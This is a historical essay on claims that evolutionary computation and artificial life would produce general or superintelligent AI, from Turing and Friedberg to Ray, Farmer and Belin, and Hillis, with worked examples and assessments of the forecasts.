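# Artificial life and evolutionary computation as routes to general or superintelligent AI: the claims and how they fared

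## Evolutionary computation, artificial life and the claims made for them

Evolutionary computation is a family of methods that solve problems by repeatedly varying a population of candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes in software, machines or chemistry. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton named it in 1986 and organised its first conference in 1987. The two fields overlap because many artificial-life researchers evolve populations of programs. Most engineers who took up these methods wanted better circuit layouts or factory schedules, but others hoped for much more. The computer scientist Mitchell (1996) wrote in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* that for many people the crowning achievement of the computer revolution would be "new species of intelligent beings". In the late 1980s and the 1990s, some researchers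 and futurists predicted that evolution inside computers would produce such beings, and a few expected the results to far exceed human intelligence.

### The evolutionary loop

The best-known evolutionary method is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland of the University of Michigan devised in the 1960s. It codes each candidate solution as a string, usually of 0s and 1s. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so a 200-bit string encodes a whole route. The computer has the robot follow the route and scores the string by how close the robot ends up to the exit. This scoring rule, called the fitness function, determines which candidates reproduce. A programmer has to write the rule but doesn't have to work out a route.

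The loop begins with a population of random strings. The computer scores them all, then picks parents at random, favoring higher scores, so a strong string can become a parent several times and a weak one may leave no offspring. It cuts each pair of parents at a random point and swaps the tails to make two new strings, a step called recombination or crossover. Then it mutates the new strings by flipping a few bits at random, with a chance of perhaps one in a thousand for each bit. The offspring replace the old population, and the cycle repeats. According to Mitchell, a typical run lasts 50 to 500 or more generations.

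One generation is short enough to work by hand. The example below is the textbook author David Goldberg's, as it appears in a TJHSST school handout, *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*. Each string is a five-bit binary number from 0 to 31. Its score is the square of that number, so the best string is 11111, which scores 961.

| String | Number | Score | Share of total score | Times drawn as parent |
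|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 31% | 1 |

The average score is 293. The lottery draws 11000 twice and 01000 not at all. The computer pairs 01101 with one copy of 11000 and cuts both after the fourth bit; swapping the last bit gives 01100 (12, scoring 144) and 11001 (25, scoring 625). It pairs the other copy of 11000 with 10011 and cuts both after the second bit; swapping the last three bits gives 11011 (27, scoring 729) and 10000 (16, scoring 256). The average rises from 293 to 439 and the best score from 576 to 729. The new best string, 11011, joins the front of one fairly good parent to the back of another.

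No mutation occurred in that generation, and the next one shows why the loop needs it. Only one of the four starting strings, 01101, had a 1 in the middle position. It passed that bit to 01100, the weakest of the offspring. The next lottery did not select 01100, so every surviving string had a 0 in the middle. Swapping tails cannot restore the 1. Without mutation, the best string the population could reach was 11011, which a single flip of the middle bit would turn into 11111.

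Anyone can solve this puzzle without a computer. The method is useful when there are too many possibilities to check and nobody knows what a good one looks like. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to search for strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, played repeatedly. He encoded each strategy in 70 bits, which allows about a thousand billion billion strategies, and his population held twenty at a time. In a related method, genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs.

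### Artificial and natural selection

The designer wants the robot to reach the exit, and the fitness function encodes that goal. This is artificial selection, like the breeding of dogs and pigeons, even when the whole run is automatic. In natural selection, no breeder chooses which traits to favor. *Digital Genesis* (2015), a history of evolution in computers, summarizes Darwin's theory as the claim that if organisms vary in some heritable way and one variant helps its carriers to reproduce, that variant becomes more common over time.

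Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to produce the second kind of selection inside a computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that compete for memory, the equivalent of living space, and processor time, the equivalent of energy. Random bit flips supply the mutations, and when the memory fills up, the operating system kills old or defective programs to make room. Ray built a system called Tierra on this plan. According to *Tierra* (Ray, 1996), its only clearly defined test of fitness was the ability to replicate.

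Ray objected that under artificial selection organisms "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". In most simulations of evolution, the programmer fixes in advance which genes exist and what forms each can take, and a master program does the copying. Evolution can then only produce new combinations of those options. When the organisms are programs that copy themselves, the copying code can mutate too, and each organism's environment consists largely of other mutating organisms. If one evolves a way to live off its neighbours, they face a new selection pressure that no programmer specified. Ray said that freely evolving organisms would discover kinds of mutual exploitation no designer would think of. The hope was for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off.

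In one intermediate case, the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures that fought in pairs for possession of a block. Sims chose the contest, but, as Ray (1996) observed, each creature's opponent was also evolving, so Sims had not specified a large part of the fitness test.

Ray also inferred that evolving machine code "should be able to generate any level of complexity", because machine instructions much like Tierra's can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. But a language that can express an intelligent program does not guarantee that mutation and survival will ever reach one. Where survival is the only test, a program gains by copying itself faster or with fewer resources, and it gains by being intelligent only if its environment rewards intelligence. A designer who gives up the fitness function can no longer select for intelligence directly. Ray (1997) recognized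 part of this difficulty, arguing that digital evolution would probably go on producing variations on existing themes unless researchers created the conditions for large transitions, like the sudden spread of many-celled animals in the Cambrian period.

### General AI, superintelligence and the singularity

General AI means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine could match an average office worker at everything and still be far from superintelligent.

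The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Some writers use the word for any runaway technological change, but the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) spread the term, considered superhuman intellect essential. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) defines a singularity more strictly, as infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. This could happen in theory if machines as capable as human engineers took two years to double the speed of computers and then ran on the faster computers themselves. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Chalmers and Hutter both accept that physics would stop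 the process well before infinity.

The usual argument for expecting superintelligent AI comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

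This argument does not depend on evolution. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected earlier machines to design later ones deliberately. The vocabulary of the period made deliberate design and evolution easy to confuse. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1966 that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement "a rapid evolutionary process will begin", but he was describing a machine that improves itself and its model of itself, with no population and no selection among random variants.

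### The inference from evolution to machine minds

People who expected machine minds to evolve argued that evolution had produced human intelligence blindly, with no plan and no understanding of the result. Computers can run the same kind of process much faster than nature does, they reasoned, so computers can evolve minds. Ray's project statement, *Tierra Photoessay*, makes nearly the same argument. It gives the aim as complex and intelligent software, and one of the reasons it lists is that "evolution is the only process with a proven ability to produce intelligence". Speed was a large part of the attraction. Ray wrote that the ideal experiment would be to set up several planetary systems and observe them for billions of years, and that a computer was the practical substitute. *The Digital Jungle* (2021), in the magazine Grow by Ginkgo, describes Ray as wanting to watch the whole of evolution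 play out in real time.

Chalmers defends a similar but distinct argument. If a process with no foresight could produce human-level intelligence, then people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Engineers would not have to rerun evolution and might use a quite different method, since evolution's success serves only to show that human-level intelligence can be produced.

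### Four separate claims

The enthusiasts' inference runs together at least four claims, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The claim that intelligence can in principle be evolved is the easiest to support, because the human mind is already an example. Its supporters still have to show that a computer could reproduce whatever mattered in the process. Someone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help, or that the mind depends on something no machine can imitate, will reject the claim. So may someone who thinks the history involved was too long and intricate ever to duplicate. A single success would prove the claim, but failed experiments are weak evidence against it, because a population of programs that gets nowhere in a year of computing might still get somewhere in a billion.

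Chalmers names artificial evolution as one possible path to AI, alongside brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron), direct programming and machine learning. To be the practical route, evolution has to take fewer resources or produce better results than the others. The relevant evidence is how much computation the search uses, whether evolving populations keep improving when researchers give them more of it, and what rival methods achieve with the same resources. The chief rival turned out to be gradient descent, which trains a neural network by computing how each adjustable number affects the error and changing them all to reduce it. Mitchell reported in 1995 that many AI researchers had come to think the rules of intelligence were too complex to write by hand, and preferred methods in which complex behaviour emerges from simple rules. This part of the original case for evolution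 is a reason to give up hand-written rules, but it favours neural networks just as much, and Mitchell lists them as another example of the same philosophy.

The existence of human minds is also poor evidence that evolving them takes little computation. Shulman and Bostrom point to a selection effect, which is that observers will always find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Even if it evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would see the same history of success that people see on Earth. Repeating the process on a computer might then take a trillion attempts. This weakens the argument that evolving intelligence on a computer is practical, but not the argument that it is possible in principle.

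A forecast that human-level AI will arrive "soon" can't be tested until it has a date. Chalmers defended only the claim that it would arrive "within centuries", and noted that many advocates of the singularity meant decades. Before the forecast date, the evidence consists of trends in hardware and measured progress in software. Chalmers thought software was the bottleneck and distrusted forecasts that extended a hardware curve. If the date passes without human-level AI, that counts against the forecaster's assumptions about speed but doesn't prove that human-level AI is impossible.

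The claim of a runaway depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability doubles in a little over seven generations and grows more than ten-thousandfold after a hundred. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow. Both cases involve the same feedback loop, and we can distinguish them only by measuring how hard each improvement is to find compared with the last.

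A genetic algorithm does not have even this feedback loop by default. Its candidates improve, but the procedure that breeds them stays as the programmer wrote it, so the thousandth generation is no better at producing offspring than the first. Digital organisms come somewhat closer because their copying machinery evolves, but copying well is a different skill from designing a more intelligent successor. Chalmers fills this gap by supposing that whoever evolved a human-level machine could soon improve the evolutionary algorithm, run it for longer and get a machine that surpassed people. Good's argument would then apply, with the machines doing the designing.

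## Early attempts to evolve intelligent programs, 1948 to 1975

The idea of evolving programs is about as old as the electronic computer. *Digital Genesis* cites a count of up to ten independent inventions of the idea during the 1940s and 1950s. Several of the inventors aimed at machine intelligence from the start, and by 1960 their experiments had begun to draw objections.

### Turing's child machine

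In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, the British mathematician Alan Turing suspected that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He gave evolution as one kind, in which "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value" (extract in Langdon's *Genetic Programming entries for Alan M Turing*). The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay". It came out only after Turing's death.

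Turing used the idea two years later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He supposed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could fill the storage in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He proposed a faster method, which was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. The first such program would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two.

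Turing compared his proposal to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter could measure it sooner. An experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could also probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a random mutation. Both reasons depend on a person who understands something about the machine, so even complete success would have been weak evidence that blind variation could achieve the same result.

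Turing reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. He published no detailed account of it.

### Barricelli's numerical organisms

More substantial experiments began in 1953, when the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli joined John von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Von Neumann had been designing machines on paper that could copy themselves and pass on their mutations. Barricelli used a row of cells in a real computer. The contents of certain other cells determined whether a cell's contents persisted to the next step, so some combinations could sustain themselves. According to *Digital Genesis*, collections of cells formed spontaneously and reproduced, some exchanged material, and some were parasites on others.

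Barricelli wanted to produce "unlimited evolution", which researchers now call open-ended evolution. In later work he also made his organisms compete at Tac Tix, a simple two-player game. When two organisms tried to reproduce into the same space, the computer decoded each one into a strategy for the game and let the winner reproduce. The contest rewarded something besides copying, but only skill at Tac Tix, so it could drive no further improvement once a population played perfectly.

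### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student who spent the summer of 1957 at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie, New York, wanted to obtain working computer programs. In *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, published in The Harvard Crimson in January 1958, he spoke of machines that might translate languages, practise a profession or direct an organisation. He argued that people must either reduce such activities to an exact science or build a machine that can do things "without being told precisely how".

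In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg (1958) used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer, which he named Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". Each of Herman's programs had 64 fixed positions, with one instruction in each. One task was to compute the AND of two bits in memory (1 if both bits are 1, otherwise 0) and put the answer in an assigned location. The system generated a random program, ran it and noted whether it succeeded. After a success, the system credited each instruction in the program for the position it occupied, which made that instruction more likely to appear there in later trials. Friedberg expected the instructions most often associated with success to take over.

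This was a kind of variation and selection, but without a genetic algorithm's population of whole programs. Each instruction competed only with rivals for its own position, and the program was whatever combination of instructions held the 64 positions at the time.

Friedberg's machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have, according to Marvin Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). Pure chance here means writing 64 random instructions, testing them, and starting again with a new random set if they fail. Friedberg's machine was slower because it changed too little after a failure. The next program was nearly the same as the last one and usually failed for the same reason, so most of the trials were wasted. Friedberg told the Crimson that he was only as close to his ultimate goals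 as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb was to discovering radio.

In a sequel, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) changed the learner and compared runs with and without the scoring of instructions. They concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning, because the scored runs did better. Minsky disagreed. With the changes, and with some useful instructions planted at the start, the system had improved only to slightly worse than chance. Minsky thought each change helped by making the search take larger and more random steps, which brought its performance closer to chance. He wanted to see results better than chance before crediting the scoring, which seems fair.

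The sequel's more convincing gain came from splitting a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty. If one random program in a thousand does a certain job, and one in a thousand does a second, unrelated job, then only about one in a million does both. Searching for each job separately takes only about two thousand trials. But someone has to know how to divide the problem, and Minsky noted that the sequel's demonstration used no reinforcement.

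### Minsky's diagnosis

Many search methods, including most evolutionary ones, depend on some form of hill-climbing, which means changing a candidate slightly, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. Minsky thought that on really difficult problems the trouble was finding any significant peak at all, whereas critics usually worried that the search would get stuck on a minor one. He reasoned that a small change usually makes either no difference to the score or a large one, so the landscape is mostly flat, and a search that takes small steps gets no information about which way to go. He called this the mesa phenomenon.

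In the AND task, for example, a program that computes the answer correctly but writes it to the wrong location may score no better than gibberish, even though it is one instruction away from perfect. A program that always writes 0 is right for three of the four possible input combinations, yet it contains none of the parts that a correct program needs.

Minsky observed that a device that can pick the better of any two candidates gives, by itself, no improvement over trying everything. The searcher also needs a way to move from good candidates to others that are likely to be good, and whether that is possible depends on how the candidates are written down and varied. Minsky allowed that hill-climbing might still work with a different scheme for relating one candidate to another. His diagnosis therefore counts heavily against editing machine code one instruction at a time, but much less against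 evolving programs in general. The worry has lasted, however, and *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a 2018 analysis of evolutionary algorithms, quotes a judgment that computer code is less robust than genetic code and therefore poorly suited to evolution.

Minsky also complained about the difficulty of assigning credit. A game of chess may involve a million internal decisions and end in a single result, and giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only when the decisions are nearly independent. In a working program, the credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together. He concluded that a learner would need a graded series of problems, each solvable with methods learned from the previous one. The alternatives were to supply advanced resources at the outset or to rely on "the fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution".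 He added that even natural evolution must have developed specialised machinery early on, such as the crossing-over of chromosomes, to handle useful groups of genes.

Minsky didn't expect faster hardware to make blind search practical. Exploring every line of play in chess involves some 10¹²⁰ moves, and he reckoned that a computer made from all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long. Hans Bremermann, a mathematician who was among the first to experiment with what became genetic algorithms, was not sceptical of the aim, and had titled a 1958 report *The Evolution of Intelligence*. But in 1962 he calculated that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running at that limit for ten billion years, would process fewer than 10⁹³ bits. The limit doesn't rule out evolving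 a mind, since natural evolution never checked every possibility either. But it does mean that selection must steer the search away from nearly all the possibilities, and Friedberg's machine had done worse with selection than without it.

### Fogel, Owens and Walsh

Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, three researchers in San Diego, chose to evolve finite-state machines, which are easier to mutate than machine code. In *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965), they wrote that artificial intelligence "can be approached through the fast-time evolution of finite-state machines". In 1966 they published a book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, and a journal article whose summary describes a computer taking the place of the Galapagos Islands.

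Fogel held that intelligent behaviour requires the ability to predict one's environment and to turn those predictions into a suitable response, given some goal, as his son David Fogel (1994) explains in *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization*. The three men therefore represented the environment as a string of symbols and evolved machines to predict the next symbol.

A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. At each step it reads a symbol, and that symbol and the current state determine its output and its next state. Its current state is its only memory. The small machine below, made up for illustration, starts in state A, and its task is to predict the sequence 0110110110.

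| Current state | Symbol read | Prediction | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | A |
| A | 1 | 1 | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | A |

This machine always predicts 1. It makes nine predictions, one after each symbol but the last, and gets six right. A mutation then changes the prediction in the bottom row from 1 to 0. The mutant reads the opening 0, predicts 1 and stays in A. It reads a 1, predicts 1 again and moves to B. There it reads the second 1, predicts 0 and returns to A, where the cycle repeats, so it gets all nine predictions right.

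In the 1965 version of the method, a single parent produces a single mutant, and whichever machine scores higher on the whole history of symbols so far becomes the next parent. David Fogel describes a version with a population, in which each parent produces mutants and the best machines survive. A mutation can change an output, change a transition between states, add a state, delete a state, or change the starting state. The best machine makes the real prediction of the next symbol. The true symbol is then added to the history, and evolution resumes with the longer history.

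Even the toy machine has mesas. Nine single mutations are possible, not counting those that add or delete states. Six of them leave the score unchanged, two cut it from six to three, and one raises it to nine. Longer sequences and larger machines reduce the problem, because a changed prediction then affects only the steps at which the machine uses it, but a changed transition can still disrupt every later step.

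A good score could also mean little. One of the test sequences in the book marked which whole numbers are prime. Primes become rarer as the numbers grow, and a one-state machine that always answers "not prime" is right for 832 of the first 1,000. No finite-state machine could predict the entire sequence correctly. If it never made a mistake, each symbol it read would match its previous prediction, so with a limited number of states its predictions would eventually repeat in a fixed cycle, but the sequence of primes never settles into one.

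Prediction may well be necessary for intelligence, as Fogel believed. To show that evolving predictors was a route to artificial intelligence, he and his colleagues would have needed machines that kept improving as the environment became more complicated, and some reason to expect the improvement to continue. Their experiments used small machines and short alphabets, and fell far short of showing this.

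The book got a hostile reception. Robert Lindsay, who had written an early program for understanding English sentences, attacked it in a 1968 review for the journal *Contemporary Psychology*. The defence came late and mostly from Fogel's own circle. In the 1990s David Fogel evolved finite-state machines with at most eight states to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. They quickly converged on cooperation, which he interpreted as the machines learning to predict each other's behaviour. Lawrence Fogel, Peter Angeline and David Fogel also returned to the original prediction task, this time letting each machine carry and evolve settings for its own mutations. The change seemed to improve results on two simple prediction problems. These experiments are decent evidence that the method works as a search procedure, but they do little to support the claim in the book's title,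 because the test problems were still simple some thirty years later.

### Evolutionary search in the years of symbolic AI

By the time of Lindsay's review, the leading approach to AI was what is now called symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules that people have worked out. Its early results were much stronger than Friedberg's. Minsky described the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs by working backwards from the theorem. Arthur Samuel's checkers program matched average human ability, partly by learning. At each move it scored the position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to adjust the weights in its scoring formula. Samuel's program therefore got feedback at every move, while Friedberg's got only a success or a failure for the whole program.

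Most people who worked on evolutionary methods had more modest aims than Barricelli. According to *Digital Genesis*, from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s they mainly treated evolution as a practical tool for optimisation. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany took a list of real numbers, added a small random amount to each, and kept the new list if it was better. Rechenberg worked out that, on a simple bowl-shaped problem, the best size for these changes is proportional to the remaining distance from the solution and inversely proportional to the length of the list. A few researchers kept the older ambition, including Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee, who experimented with an artificial ecosystem in 1970.

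John Holland's *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) presented a mathematical theory of genetic algorithms, whose best-known result is the schema theorem. Holland made crossover the main source of new candidates and gave mutation a minor role. He proposed that genetic algorithms find "building blocks", short groups of symbols that work well together, and combine them into larger ones. If he was right, selection could reward whole groups, an ability Minsky had found missing from Friedberg's machine. Nearly twenty years later, David Fogel judged that the experiments had still not clearly confirmed the proposal.

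## Forecasts that evolved machines would overtake humans, 1987 to 1999

By the late 1980s computers were roughly a thousand times as powerful as those Fogel, Owens and Walsh had used in the 1960s. Researchers and writers began to predict that evolution inside computers would produce new forms of life and, eventually, minds better than human ones. Nearly all the forecasters borrowed the vocabulary of evolution, but several of the best-known forecasts did not depend on evolving programs.

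### Langton and the aims of artificial life

Langton's stated aims were in biology. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, reports that he wanted to compare life on Earth with other forms life could take. Langton compared biologists, who could study only the one kind of life found on Earth, to early chemists, who could study only the substances they found in nature. Chemists learned much more once they could make compounds to suit their questions, and Langton hoped synthetic life would do the same for biology.

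Langton also thought that life depends on an organism's logical form, not its material, so a program with the right form would really be alive. The science writer John Horgan calls this view "strong a-life" in *From Complexity to Perplexity* (1995). If Langton was right, evolution in a computer is real evolution, which removes one objection in principle to evolving intelligence. But it doesn't follow that the process would be quick, or quicker than some other method. Langton wrote in 1994 that artificial life would "ultimately reach beyond biology" and take in culture and technology, but this is too vague to count as a forecast of superhuman machines.

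Some of his colleagues went further. According to Hayles, both Ray and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks believed people would eventually be able to evolve the equivalent of human intelligence inside a computer. Brooks argued that 95% of the years evolution took to reach human intelligence had passed by the time insects appeared. On this view, moving around and coping with a changing environment is the hard part, and reasoning follows fairly quickly.

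Elapsed time is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a step can happen quickly and still have been very unlikely. Of all the animal lineages that evolved to move around, only one went on to build computers. Brooks's own insect-like robots were also largely designed. His six-legged robot Genghis had to learn to walk again each time it started up, but Brooks had worked out the control system that let it learn.

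### Farmer and Belin's arithmetic

*Artificial Life* (1990), by J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, of the law firm Shute, Mihaly and Weinberger, gave the most detailed timetable for artificial life. They wrote it for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where the participants' efforts would lead in fifty to one hundred years. Farmer and Belin answered that organisms originally designed by people would probably emerge within that time, and that they would reproduce, evolve and be alive by any reasonable definition. They wrote that these organisms might ultimately become far more intelligent than humans, but they did not say when.

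To judge when the hardware would be ready, they estimated the power of the human brain at 10¹² bits per second, assuming 10¹⁰ neurons that each switch at 100 bits per second. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubled about every two. If that continued, computers would match the brain in about 2025, and by 2030 they would be a million times as powerful as those of 1990.

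Farmer and Belin did not give the power of the computer they started from, but their other figures imply roughly 6 million bits per second. Thirty-five years of growth at their rate multiplies computing power by about 180,000, and dividing 10¹² bits per second by that factor gives the starting power.

They pointed out that the date of parity hardly depends on the estimate of the brain's power. If the brain is a thousand times as powerful as they assumed, parity comes only twenty years later. A tenfold error shifts the date by less than seven years. Muehlhauser (2016) notes in a study of past AI forecasts that the modern count of neurons is 86 billion, and using that figure delays parity by about six years.

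The growth rate matters much more. If a thousandfold increase took thirty years instead of twenty, parity would be delayed from 2025 to about 2042, and if growth stopped, parity might never come. Growth turned out to be fast enough, and a single graphics card now moves more than 10¹² bits per second.

The 2025 date was a forecast about hardware. Artificial life could need less powerful hardware than the forecast described, because it need not be as complicated as a human brain. Farmer and Belin thought it quite possible that computers in 1990 could already simulate the essential information processing of a bacterium.

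Farmer and Belin expected software to be the harder limit. Small random changes break an ordinary program, whereas organisms usually survive them. Artificial life would need programs that learn from experience, write other programs, and pursue goals in situations nobody has fully specified. Farmer and Belin could not tell whether this required a few broad breakthroughs or "a long trail of piece-meal and highly specialized discoveries". They believed that stable, self-reproducing artificial life needed only a few breakthroughs. If so, it "should fully emerge" by the middle of the twenty-first century, but if they were wrong, it could take much longer.

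Farmer and Belin had little evidence from software, and they said so. Computer viruses copied themselves, and one had halted many computers at American universities and laboratories in 1988. But random changes to a virus almost always destroyed it, so viruses evolved mainly because programmers rewrote them. In a simulation called VENUS, primitive self-copying programs had arisen from partly random beginnings, and Langton had found self-copying patterns that survived disturbance. Neither the programs nor the patterns had evolved beyond a fairly simple level. Farmer and Belin said this was probably the central problem of the field, and they ended by saying that they had been intentionally provocative and might be wrong.

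Farmer and Belin also expected deliberate design to matter more than blind mutation. They contrasted Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which parents pass on what they have acquired. A giraffe that stretches its neck doesn't have longer-necked young, but people do hand down what they learn, and Farmer and Belin thought this explained how human culture had advanced enough in perhaps fifty thousand years to put people on the Moon. Artificial organisms would combine the advantages of both kinds of evolution. People would deliberately improve the organisms' designs, and the organisms would later do it themselves. Farmer and Belin expected such rapid change for this reason. The process they described is more like Good's machine that designs its successor than like a genetic algorithm, so their paper is weak support for the idea that selection among random variants will produce a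 mind.

### Hillis and the three hundred years

W. Daniel Hillis made the clearest case for evolution as the practical route. In 1983 he had started Thinking Machines Corporation to build the Connection Machine, a computer with tens of thousands of simple processors working at once. The eventual aim was a machine that could think. Hillis (1996), in *Close To The Singularity*, recalled that he had naively believed engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. He still thought they could in principle, but reckoned it would take three hundred years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime.

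Hillis thought the difficulty was how engineers handle complexity. They divide a project into modules, agree on how the modules will connect, and assign a team to build each one. A mind built this way would have a vision module, a grammar module and so on. The vision team would then ask for a depth-perception module, and that module's team would divide its job again, until tens of thousands of people were building modules. Hillis doubted that the brain divides so neatly. In living things, the parts interact in ways that don't follow any such hierarchy.

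Evolution had produced human beings without anyone designing them, and Hillis thought computers were now fast enough to imitate it. He would start with a hundred million random programs and breed from the best tenth. He had evolved programs that sorted lists very efficiently, but could not explain how they worked. He said the same approach "may actually be used to produce the thinking machine".

Hillis gave no calculation for the three hundred years, so the figure is best read as "far too long". He compared only engineering and evolution, which he told the writer Kevin Kelly were the only two known ways to make extremely complicated things. Training a neural network is a third way, since the engineers neither design the details of the finished network nor breed a population of networks. The omission was understandable, because neural networks had so far achieved only limited success, as Kelly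 (1994) reports in the chapter *Artificial Evolution*.

The other half of Hillis's argument was speed. A generation took a few milliseconds, so he could run the equivalent of millions of years of evolution in a few minutes. The equivalence holds if one counts only generations. At three milliseconds each, 300,000 generations take fifteen minutes, while 300,000 human generations of twenty years would take six million years. But a generation can be that short only when a program can be tested in milliseconds, as a sorting program can. If it took an hour to test whether a candidate could hold a sensible conversation, 300,000 generations would take 34 years, even with enough processors to test every candidate at once.

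A fitness function for sorting is easy to write because anyone can check whether a list is in order, and a partly ordered list can earn partial credit. Nobody knew how to write a comparable function for thinking, least of all one that would reward the early, unintelligent ancestors of a thinking program for making progress.

Hillis had been more cautious a few years earlier. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior* (1988), he used the amount a person can remember to estimate the hardware a mind would need. Experiments suggested that people commit at most a few bits per second to long-term memory, so he put everything a person has learned at about 10⁹ bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. A machine that stored this at 10% efficiency and searched most of it several times a second would have to read about 10¹¹ bits per second, which the Connection Machine could already do.

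By Hillis's own estimate, hardware was no longer the obstacle, and even by Farmer and Belin's higher figure the Connection Machine was only a factor of ten short, or about seven years' growth. Hillis still lacked a program. He guessed that evolution or some similar process would produce a sort of empty mind, not intelligent in itself, that people would have to fill with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. Turing had hoped to do the same with his child machine. Hillis admitted to being "propelled more by hope than by the probability of success".

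By the mid-1990s he was also forecasting runaway progress in computing. Engineers were using computers to design faster computers, with which they could then repeat the process more quickly. He called this "autocatalytic", a term from chemistry for a reaction whose product speeds up the reaction. He said that something fundamentally new was coming "very soon—in our lifetimes", and that humanity was close to the singularity.

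The loop Hillis described is real, but it only speeds up the hardware. Faster computers run more generations of the same evolutionary search, and it is uncertain whether more generations lead to a mind. Hillis was also unsure what was coming. He wrote that it might be intelligent machines, or that telecommunications might merge people into a global organism.

### Kelly and the end of engineering

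Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, brought these ideas to a wide readership in his 1994 book *Out of Control*. He compared Ray's digital organisms to Benjamin Franklin's laboratory sparks. Electricity had become the main organising force in society two centuries after Franklin, and Kelly predicted that "artificial adaptation" would do the same in another two hundred years. He also wrote that many technicians now saw evolution as the spark that could create both artificial life and artificial intelligence, but he set no date for a thinking machine.

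Kelly argued largely from the size of software. The program that routed long-distance telephone calls had about 2 million lines, and three faulty lines had caused a series of outages in the summer of 1990. A new operating system from Microsoft had 4 million. Kelly expected programs of a hundred million lines before long and thought that engineers would be unable to test them, let alone keep them running. He called artificial evolution "the end of engineering's hegemony". Hillis proposed evolving the software that flies an aeroplane while smaller programs evolved to make it crash, and said he would rather fly on the result than on software he had written himself.

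Ray applied the argument to computers with many processors, because he doubted that people would ever write software that used them fully. *Out of Control* quotes him as saying that for distributed systems "evolution is the natural way to program". These are reasons to think that large programs are hard to write, but they don't show that evolution can write them. The programs that Hillis and Ray had evolved were tiny.

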